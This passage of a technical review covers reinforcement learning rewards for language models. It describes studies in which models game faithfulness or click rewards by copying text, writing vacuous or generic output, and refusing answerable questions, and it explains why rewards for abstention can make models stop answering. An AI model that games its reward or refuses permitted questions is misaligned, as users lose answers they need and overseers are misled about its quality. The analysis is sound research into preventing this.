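Pham and colleagues argue that changing the strength of the KL penalty would not have removed these shortcuts. The best policy under such a penalty weights each answer by e^(R/β), so at their β of 0.04 an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of e^5, about 150, over an answer with a reward of 0.8. A larger β shrinks this factor, but it always stays above 1. GRPO's standardisation changes the numbers but still favours whatever raises the reward.

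They also tried subtracting λ times the share of copied words from the reward. For Qwen they set λ to 0.071, the gap between the support rates of copied and authored sentences on the training questions, so that copying would no longer bring a higher reward. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model now declined to answer 64.5% of ASQA questions and 95.4% of questions from ELI5, an open-ended set that they had not used in training.

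A small λ can have such a large effect because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Suppose seven answers in a group are fully supported and copy 30% of their words, which gives each a reward of 0.979. The eighth says the passages do not contain the answer. If the checker accepts that sentence, the refusal's reward is 1, only 0.021 higher than the others, but its advantage is about +2.6.

The checker evidently accepted most refusals. Even if every other answer had earned 100, refusals must have averaged at least 88 for the mean reward to reach 92.0. Many of these refusals were also wrong. Across all the tests, 47.2% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered at least in part, according to a judge model. By contrast, 85.4% of the starting models' refusals were on questions that the passages did not answer.

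### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO makes the reward's faults worse by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. The researchers applied it to samples from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability would change, it would have reinforced 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored sentences that add something to the question and have support in the passages), but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones.

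Their repair, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence must pass three tests:

1. Fewer than half its words lie in copied runs.
2. The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 when it sees the passages.

A sentence that fails any test earns 0. One that passes all three earns

1 − ln p / ln 0.5.

This credit rises with the checker's confidence and is 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The program then standardises the credits across the sentences from all the answers in the group, as GRPO does with the rewards of whole answers. Every token in a sentence gets that sentence's standardised credit as its advantage. The marker that ends the answer gets an advantage of zero, so the method doesn't directly reward stopping or continuing.

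For example, suppose a group has two answers. The first has two grounded sentences and a copied one, all supported, so its faithfulness reward is 1. The second has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one, so its reward is 2/3. If the checker is certain about all four grounded sentences, the two methods give these advantages:

| Sentence | GRPO with faithfulness reward | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, each grounded sentence | +1 | +0.71 |
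| First answer, copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, each grounded sentence | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO discourages the second answer's two supported sentences because the answer also contains an unsupported one. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the answer's reward to 1, so the faithfulness reward also encourages the model to write less.

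Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. This follows because such sentences get the lowest possible credit, 0, and standardisation preserves the order of the credits.

The guarantee has gaps. If all eight answers in a group are "A film was made.", every credit is 0 and the group gives no reward-based update, as in any all-wrong group. ASC can therefore discourage the template while the model still writes other things, but can't correct a model that writes nothing else. A grounded sentence can also get a negative advantage if its credit is below the group's mean. And the proof covers only sentences that the tests catch. The collapsed Llama model gave almost no reference answers, yet the question-only test classed only 58.9% of its supported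 authored sentences as vacuous. If a question doesn't mention a film, "A film was made." passes the second test despite being useless.

### Results across models and corpora

The researchers trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from two collections and tested each on those two and on three others, making 20 combinations. They used a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, to measure the share of authored sentences that the passages did not support. A second checker, also absent from training, counted the supported authored sentences in each answer. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five collections:

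| Training | Unsupported authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Faithfulness reward, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Faithfulness reward, KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 13.3% | 0.2% |

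The copy penalty has the lowest error rate only because the model declined about four questions in five. Like ASC, the sentence reward compares sentences within a group, but it scores them only on support, without ASC's tests for copying and vacuity. It increased copying relative to the model before training in all 20 combinations, so a finer unit of comparison is not enough without a better definition of a good sentence.

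With ASC, the error rate fell in all 20 combinations, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. None of the 20 showed a marked rise in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a marked fall in length. The three alternatives had at least one of these problems in 55 of 60 results. When the researchers removed the vacuity test from ASC on Qwen3.5-9B, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on one of the unfamiliar collections doubled.

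Gemma's figures imply a 38% reduction in errors for Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, but the true reduction may be smaller. Human annotators found 33.2% of the starting model's sampled sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC model's, a reduction of about a quarter. The additional supported sentences also did little for overall preference. Two judge models chose ASC's answers over the starting model's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, practically a tie, though they preferred ASC to each of the other trained versions. Human annotators leaned towards ASC, choosing its answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the starting model's in 12, with the rest ties.

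Pham and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All three tests are simple, and two depend on the accuracy of one checker. The copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own sentence. They trained each alternative only once and did not test models above 9 billion parameters.

ASC also discourages justified refusals, because saying that the passages lack the answer usually earns no credit. The trained models answered most of the questions that the starting models had rightly declined. The judge preferred the refusals on these questions, giving ASC a win rate of only 32.3%. The researchers suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for refusing when the passages lack the answer.

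### Precision and coverage in customer support

The faithfulness reward measures precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported. It penalizes errors but gives no credit for content, so a model can score well by stating less. Coverage is the share of the expected content that the model states. Measuring it requires a record of that content, which ASC does not use.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used past replies by human operators as references to train Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about a company's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. Operators sometimes relied on records that the model could not see, so the researchers split the replies into factual claims and checked each against the company's documents and the available customer data. They could fully verify 74.8% of 8,680 claims. Requiring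 the model to reproduce the rest for full reward would teach it to state things it could not know.

They compared rewards based on precision p, on coverage c of the verified claims, and on both through the formula F1 = 2pc / (p + c):

| Reward | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Outcomes that met the customer's need | Conversations given a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
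| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| F1 of both | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model answered fewer customers and met their needs less often than when rewarded for F1. Stoianov and colleagues consider this consistent with evasion, since the model can avoid errors by replying briefly, leaving part of a request unanswered or passing the customer to a person. A clarifying question that states no facts cannot contain factual errors, so they capped the precision of such replies at 0.6. Even with the cap, an empty reply scores higher than an answer with an expected precision below 0.6. Under F1, the same reply gets no reward because its coverage is zero.

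The effect was far milder than Llama's collapse, with a difference of only 3.6 percentage points in text answers. The cap probably helped, as did a rule that rewarded handoffs only in certain circumstances. Adding coverage raised the share of flagged answers from 24.8% to 32.5%. Coverage alone was much worse, because there was no penalty for adding false statements to the true ones.

The researchers later replaced F1 with

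p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

A fully supported answer that covers none of the operator's claims now scores 0.3 instead of 0, so a correct answer that the operator did not give can still receive some reward. An answer with full coverage and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.5, compared with 0.67 under F1, so unsupported claims reduce the score more. With the other parts of the reward unchanged, the new formula lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3% and changed the other two measures by less than two points.

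Penalties for specific faults improved helpfulness more. Support experts reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned their comments into ten checks for problems such as misleading explanations of delayed payments. They also penalised the model for missing the customer's need. The final model gave text answers in 88.9% of conversations, met the customer's need in 71.5%, and had 8.6% of its answers flagged. Unlike ASC, its reward also gave at least half coverage for an honest refusal when the request was unanswerable.

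### One suggestion for nearly every image

A reward can also produce generic output when it measures appeal instead of errors. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a model for Alibaba's Qwen App that suggests further edits to a user's image. They trained a reward model on users' clicks, then tested optimising its score without the rewards that normally kept the suggestions varied and close to the starting model's style.

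The click score rose throughout the 160 training steps, but the model ended up reusing essentially one generic edit across 99.9% of images. A developer has to compare lists for different images to see this collapse, because suggestions within a single list almost never repeated one another (0.1% redundancy).

The immediate cause differs from the faithfulness case because the click score did reward something users wanted. But neither reward required the output to contain anything specific to its input. "A film was made." fits almost any question about a film, and an offer to brighten the colours would fit almost any photograph.

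The full system included a reward much closer to faithfulness, equal to one minus the share of suggestions that conflicted with the image. A suggestion conflicts if it changes an object that isn't there or asks for something already true of the image. A generic edit is safe under this rule because it names no object, so it can't name a missing one. Wrongly rejecting good suggestions would add to the pressure towards generic ones. The researchers' earlier checker rejected 22.2% of excellent suggestions, and the new one rejected 0.6%.

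The model did not collapse in the full system. Conflicting suggestions fell from 3.7% to 0.9%, and reuse across images was 54.3%, slightly below the 57.3% before reinforcement learning. This suggests that a reward for avoiding errors can be safe alongside rewards for appeal, variety and closeness to the starting model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the conflict reward alone, so their results don't show whether doing so would have caused a collapse, or which of the other rewards prevented one.

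## Rewards for "I don't know" and penalties for wrong answers

Authored-Sentence Credit usually gives no credit for an honest refusal, and neither do most rewards for factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models state falsehoods partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever p is above zero. A model that knows nothing about a parish clerk's birthday can name a day of the year and be right about once in 365 attempts.

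Kalai and colleagues reviewed the evaluations behind popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, while declining every question scores nothing. A benchmark affects training directly only when developers also train on it, as they often do with GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Otherwise it affects which models they choose to release. Ravikumar also cites a test on 20 datasets in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that figure comes from only two pairs of models.

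### Two scoring rules and their thresholds

A developer can make abstention worthwhile by paying for it or by penalising wrong answers:

| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1 | 0 | c | c |
| Penalty | 1 | −λ | 0 | λ/(1 + λ) |

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the model's answer is correct with probability p. If "I don't know" earns c and a wrong answer earns 0, answering earns p on average, so it earns more than abstaining when p is above c. If a wrong answer instead loses λ and "I don't know" earns 0, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is above λ/(1 + λ). Statisticians call answering only above such a threshold Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide. Vempala recommends the penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the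 paper he wrote with Kalai.

The two rules are equivalent. Adding λ to every reward in the second row and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ/(1 + λ) for abstaining. That is the first row with c = λ/(1 + λ), or λ = c/(1 − c). A reward of 0.5 for abstaining corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a reward of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Because GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, both versions give the same advantages. With Dr. GRPO, the penalty version gives advantages (1 + λ) times as large.

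These thresholds describe the best choice for a model that knows its own chance of being right, but training may not lead a model to make that choice.

### A payment of 0.05 that stopped a model from answering

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, which sends several queries to a search engine before it answers. The questions required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the agent could reply "not enough information" instead of answering. The researchers used GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty. Some runs started from the instruction-tuned model, and others started after supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model.

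| Warm start | Payment for abstaining | Refusals | Right answers, all questions | Right answers, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| No | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| No | 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Yes | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Yes | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing should favour refusal only when the model has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Yet the same model, trained without this reward, learned to answer about half the test questions correctly.

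GRPO's standardisation probably explains the collapse, although the researchers did not test this inference from the formula. If a group has one refusal and 15 wrong answers, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone right answer would get. If one of the other 15 outputs is right, the refusal's advantage falls to −0.06. Refusals therefore gain mainly from groups with no right answer, and an agent that has not yet learned to search produces many such groups.

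If the agent answers a question correctly in 10% of its attempts, an attempt earns 0.10 on average, twice the reward for refusing. But in a group of one refusal and 15 attempts, the refusal's average advantage is about +0.64, so training makes refusing more likely. That advantage falls to zero only when the success rate reaches about 16%, so dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples the intended threshold of 5%. The actual advantages also included scores for the agent's citations, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

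A refusal is also much easier to produce than a successful search. An instruction-tuned model may already decline by default when it doesn't recognise a subject, so training would have refusals to reinforce from the start. With a warm start, the agent succeeded more often, so more groups contained a right answer and the same rewards for refusing had a much weaker effect. But raising that reward from 0 to 0.80 still reduced the total number of right answers, although it made the answers the model did give more reliable.

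### A separate payment for each question

To avoid a single payment for all questions, Zhang and colleagues developed Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL). Before training, they sample answers from a version of the model that does not abstain and measure its success rate p on each question. The base payment for refusing that question is

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ,

where γ, which they call the courage factor, is between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the payment and encourages the agent to search. At γ = 0.2, a refusal earns 0.45 if the model never answered the question correctly, 0.37 if it succeeded 10% of the time and 0.13 if it succeeded half the time. A right answer still earns 1, so if the success rate has not changed since the measurement, answering pays above about 24%. At γ = 1, it pays above 50%.

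During training, the program compares the refusal rate in each batch with the rate expected from the measurements. If the model refuses too often, the program lowers the reward for refusing, down to −1 when the model refuses everything. If the model refuses too rarely, the program raises the reward, up to 1. For example, suppose the expected refusal rate is 25% and the observed rate is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. The reward for refusing a question with a 10% success rate then falls halfway from 0.37 to −1, to about −0.32. The program smooths these changes so that one unusual batch has little effect.

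With γ = 0.2 and no warm start, the model refused 24.6% of questions instead of nearly all of them, and 59.1% of its answers were correct. With a warm start, it refused 19.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, but its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

AWA-RL's improvement over a fixed reward for refusing is smaller when both models refuse about equally often. With a warm start and γ = 0.25, the AWA-RL model refused 22.5% of questions and answered 50.9% correctly. With a fixed reward of 0.20, the model refused 23.9% and answered 48.8% correctly. The main benefit of AWA-RL was preventing the collapse in the runs without a warm start.

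Once the correction makes the reward for refusing negative, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than an honest refusal, so the program restores answering partly by rewarding guesses. The correction also changes the refusal reward for every question based on the overall refusal rate. If the model refuses too many arithmetic questions, it also gets a lower reward for declining to guess a birthday.

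The success rates come from a single measurement before training, so they go out of date as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related fairness problem. Models often know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, and AWA-RL gives them a larger reward for refusing questions they initially answer poorly. The researchers tested the method on only one model and one kind of task, and developers still have to tune γ for their own data.

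Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was not a reliable substitute. When they made up 30% of the data, the model without a warm start refused 52.2% of test questions, and the warm-started model refused 1.8%.

### Why the reward and the KL penalty can both stop working

AWA-RL had no KL penalty to keep the policy near a starting model that answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show mathematically why adding one may not help.

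Let s be the probability that the model answers a question at all, and write it as σ(v), so that v is the model's score for answering relative to abstaining. If an answer is right with probability q, it earns

m = q − λ(1 − q)

on average under the penalty rule. An abstention earns 0, so the expected reward is s × m. The reward changes v at a rate of s(1 − s)m. The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ at a rate of βs(1 − s)(v − v₀). Together they give

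change in v ∝ s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Both parts contain the factor s(1 − s). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The pull towards the starting model therefore nearly disappears when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when that pull is most needed.

The KL penalty behaves this way because it averages over outputs that the current policy produces, so it stays small when the policy stops doing something the starting model often did. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them gives a divergence of about 2.1, the natural logarithm of 1/0.12. With β at 0.01, this lowers the reward by about 0.02. The KL divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero, but developers don't normally use it for this purpose.

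If every question had its own v, the equation would still lead to sensible behaviour. The model would learn to answer questions on which m is positive and decline the others, apart from those near the threshold. The trouble comes from parameters that many questions share. Suppose λ is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%, and the training data contain two kinds of question in equal numbers:

| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Average reward for answering |
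|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | +0.45 |
| Hard half | 20% | −3.40 |

The best policy answers the easy half of the questions and declines the rest. But if both halves share one v, the average reward for answering is −1.475, so training lowers v and the model stops answering the easy questions too.

The average reward rises throughout training, so a developer who watched only that would see steady improvement. If the model initially answers 88% of both kinds of question, the average reward starts at −1.30 and approaches 0 as the model stops answering. When s is small, s falls at a rate of about |m|s², so after training time t it is roughly 1/(|m|t). The average reward, −|m|s, is then about −1/t, so it improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

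Real models have some signal that separates easy questions from hard ones, and the theory allows for one. Che and colleagues show that such a signal may still fail to prevent the collapse under three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses reward on average, because the average chance of being right is below the threshold.
2. The questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and the confidence signal these parameters use has a limited range.
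3. Abstention is an output that the model can choose during training.

If any one of these is missing, the collapse does not occur in the analysed class of policies. When all three are present, the model can still eventually recover by strengthening the signal, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how much stronger the signal must become.

### How GRPO changes the threshold

The estimate of the advantage also affects what the model learns. When answers are rare, a GRPO group usually contains at most one answer among many abstentions. In a group of eight, a lone answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The size of λ has cancelled, just as the size of a lone reward does in any GRPO group. If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is

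2.65 × (2q − 1),

which is positive when q is above one half. GRPO therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever penalty the developer chose.

With λ at 4.5, the developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being correct is above 82%, but a model that seldom answers learns to answer when that chance is above 50%. For questions between the two thresholds, the update encourages answers when they are rare and discourages them when they are common. Che and colleagues calculate that the answer rate on these questions settles at roughly one divided by the number of outputs in a group.

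The same result helps explain why the search agent stopped answering. Its reward of 0.05 for "I don't know" corresponds to a penalty of about 0.053 for wrong answers, so answering should have been worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct was above 5%. Once most outputs were refusals, GRPO raised that threshold to 50%. An agent that had not learned to search would reach it on few multi-step questions.

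DAPO, which discards unanimous groups, does not solve the problem. Che and colleagues prove that the expected reward-driven change per sampled output stays the same. A developer has to change the reward or how the program computes advantages.

### The collapse in trained language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of short factual questions on which answering everything lost reward. They restricted the first token of each reply to two choices, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the reply, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They trained the whole model without dividing advantages by the standard deviation, so GRPO's change of threshold could not cause the collapse.

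The researchers then tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge even though it now rarely answered.

In a matched set of runs, the researchers removed the reward-based updates from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged. The median on the 500 questions stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the updates from the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the matched run was 108.

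A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although the model initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered to a final median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. Few developers would continue a run that long after the model had stopped answering.

Che and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for full replies does not cover ordinary transformers, even though their experiments show such a model collapsing in the predicted way. The proof assumes that separate parameters produce answers and refusals, but an ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both and may also lack the single shared setting for answering that the proof uses. The researchers chose training questions that met the first condition and did not test freely worded refusals. Their analysis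 also omits parts of real GRPO software, such as clipping.

### Penalties just above the critical value

The collapse theory mostly treats the model's ability as fixed, but reinforcement learning often raises it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study the case where a model can become accurate enough to justify answering before it stops attempting answers.

They consider any choice between a payment the model is sure to get and a larger one it gets only if a checker accepts its work. For the penalty rule, adding λ to every reward makes abstention worth λ for certain and a right answer worth 1 + λ. If the model's attempts succeed with probability p, answering pays better when p(1 + λ) is above λ. The critical penalty is therefore

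λ* = p/(1 − p).

Above λ*, answering everything loses reward on average, which is the first condition of Che and colleagues.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70.1% of the GSM8K problems that it answered, which gives a λ* of 2.34. They then trained it for 100 steps at four penalties, using Dr. GRPO's form of the advantage:

| Penalty | Success rate needed | Abstentions after training |
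|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of λ*) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times λ*) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times λ*) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times λ*) | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

At 1.25 times the critical penalty λ*, the model would have been expected to stop answering if its success rate had stayed at 70.1%. It kept answering because its success rate passed the required 75% within 40 steps. At four times λ*, the highest penalty, the success rate reached 77% in one run and 80% in the other, short of the required 90%, before answers disappeared from the training samples. At that penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training.

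Most of the rise at 1.25 times λ* probably came from the model getting better at hard problems rather than declining them. At the lowest penalty, where the model almost never abstained, its success rate also rose, from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other. At 1.25 times λ*, the model also abstained mainly where it should have, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training and 1% of the rest.

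A control experiment on a logic task supports this explanation. The model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. The researchers deliberately gave a fixed reward for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. When the statement did not follow, the honest verdict received a larger reward if a checker accepted the model's supporting work, and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared this with rewarding the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. When the reward was 5% below the level at which honesty should persist, honesty in all four runs with the checker fell early but recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four runs with random rewards, it fell to 1% or less. The model could raise its reward by improving its work only when there was a checker.

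Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward for attempts and making it stricter once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs with this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs that used the strict reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small λ and raise it only while it stays below the current p/(1 − p), but the researchers did not test this.

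The schedule works only if training can improve the answers, so it won't help with facts the model never learned. The abstention results come from one small model, with a single run at each of the two middle penalties.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

If abstaining causes trouble by removing answers from training, a developer can require an answer every time and ask for a separate statement of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model reasons, answers, and then states the probability that its answer is right. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. They report that this improves both accuracy and calibration.

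Che and colleagues propose a similar reward as the repair for the collapse:

r = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is now the stated confidence, and α is the weight on correctness. At α = 2, the rewards are:

| Answer | Confidence 0.1 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.19 | 2.99 |
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0.19 |

If the model has a chance q of being right, it maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of c = q. Even when every answer in a group is wrong, the answers can now receive different rewards, so training on the group can make the model less confident, though it can't teach the model the right answer.

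The weight α has to be above 1. With the Brier score alone, a model that accurately reports its confidence q gets an average reward of 1 − q(1 − q). This is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 1 at q = 0, so the model could raise its reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the average becomes 1 + q + q², which always rises with q. An apology scored as a wrong answer with zero confidence would get 1, so a model with any chance of being right gets a higher average reward by attempting an answer.

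After training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold, shows answers above it and replaces the rest with "I don't know". A medical service and a quiz game could use the same model with different thresholds. Under the penalty rule, however, the developer has to choose λ before training.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold and 94% accuracy. These runs used the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse.

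A small linear classifier read the models' confidence from their internal activity after the question, rather than from what they wrote. Confidence stated in words might work less well, because Che and colleagues cite evidence that it follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. The method also needs a reliable check of correctness, because if a judge model gives credit for hedged answers, the confidence estimates will match the judge's mistakes as well as the truth.

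A confidence threshold still leaves the user with a bare "I don't know" when confidence is low. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which Bottman and Oblomkov cite among methods that train abstention directly, pairs each refusal with a clarification. If several parish clerks had the same name, asking which one the user meant would be more useful than a refusal alone. Rewarding good clarifications could also separate refusals that a fixed reward scores alike. But this requires a way to judge the clarifications, and vague requests for more details could become a new form of filler. Clarification does not help when the question is clear and the model lacks the fact.

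### When three-way rewards have worked

Several teams have used separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions without a collapse. Che and colleagues name two methods, TruthRL and TIAR, that reduced false answers without making models refuse everything. Both set λ to 1. At that value, GRPO's effective penalty equals the intended one, so the threshold stays at 50%. Che and colleagues also think it plausible that answering everything did not lose reward on those training data, since some of the questions came with retrieved passages that made them easier, but they did not measure this.

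A penalty of 1 is risky for some models and sets of questions. Ravikumar cites a factual knowledge test with this penalty on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. The other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question. According to Che and colleagues, training them on similar questions with the same penalty could start a drift towards refusal if they answer only when their confidence exceeds a sharp cutoff.

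TIAR also avoids part of GRPO's distortion by adding its reward for abstaining after standardising the other rewards, so a small reward stays small. A similar change might have helped in the earlier case, where standardisation turned a slight advantage for refusals under a copy penalty into a large one. Dr. GRPO's form of the advantage has much the same effect, but it does not prevent a collapse when the penalty is far too high, as Bottman and Oblomkov's runs at four times λ* show.

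Frequent abstention early in training does not always mean a run has failed. Bottman and Oblomkov describe earlier work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a model abstained too often for a while and then recovered under one penalty, but abstained on every question under a harsher one. The average reward can rise in both cases, but a developer can tell them apart by regularly forcing the model to answer a sample of questions. If the forced answers are right often enough to justify answering but the model keeps abstaining, training has suppressed answers the model should give.
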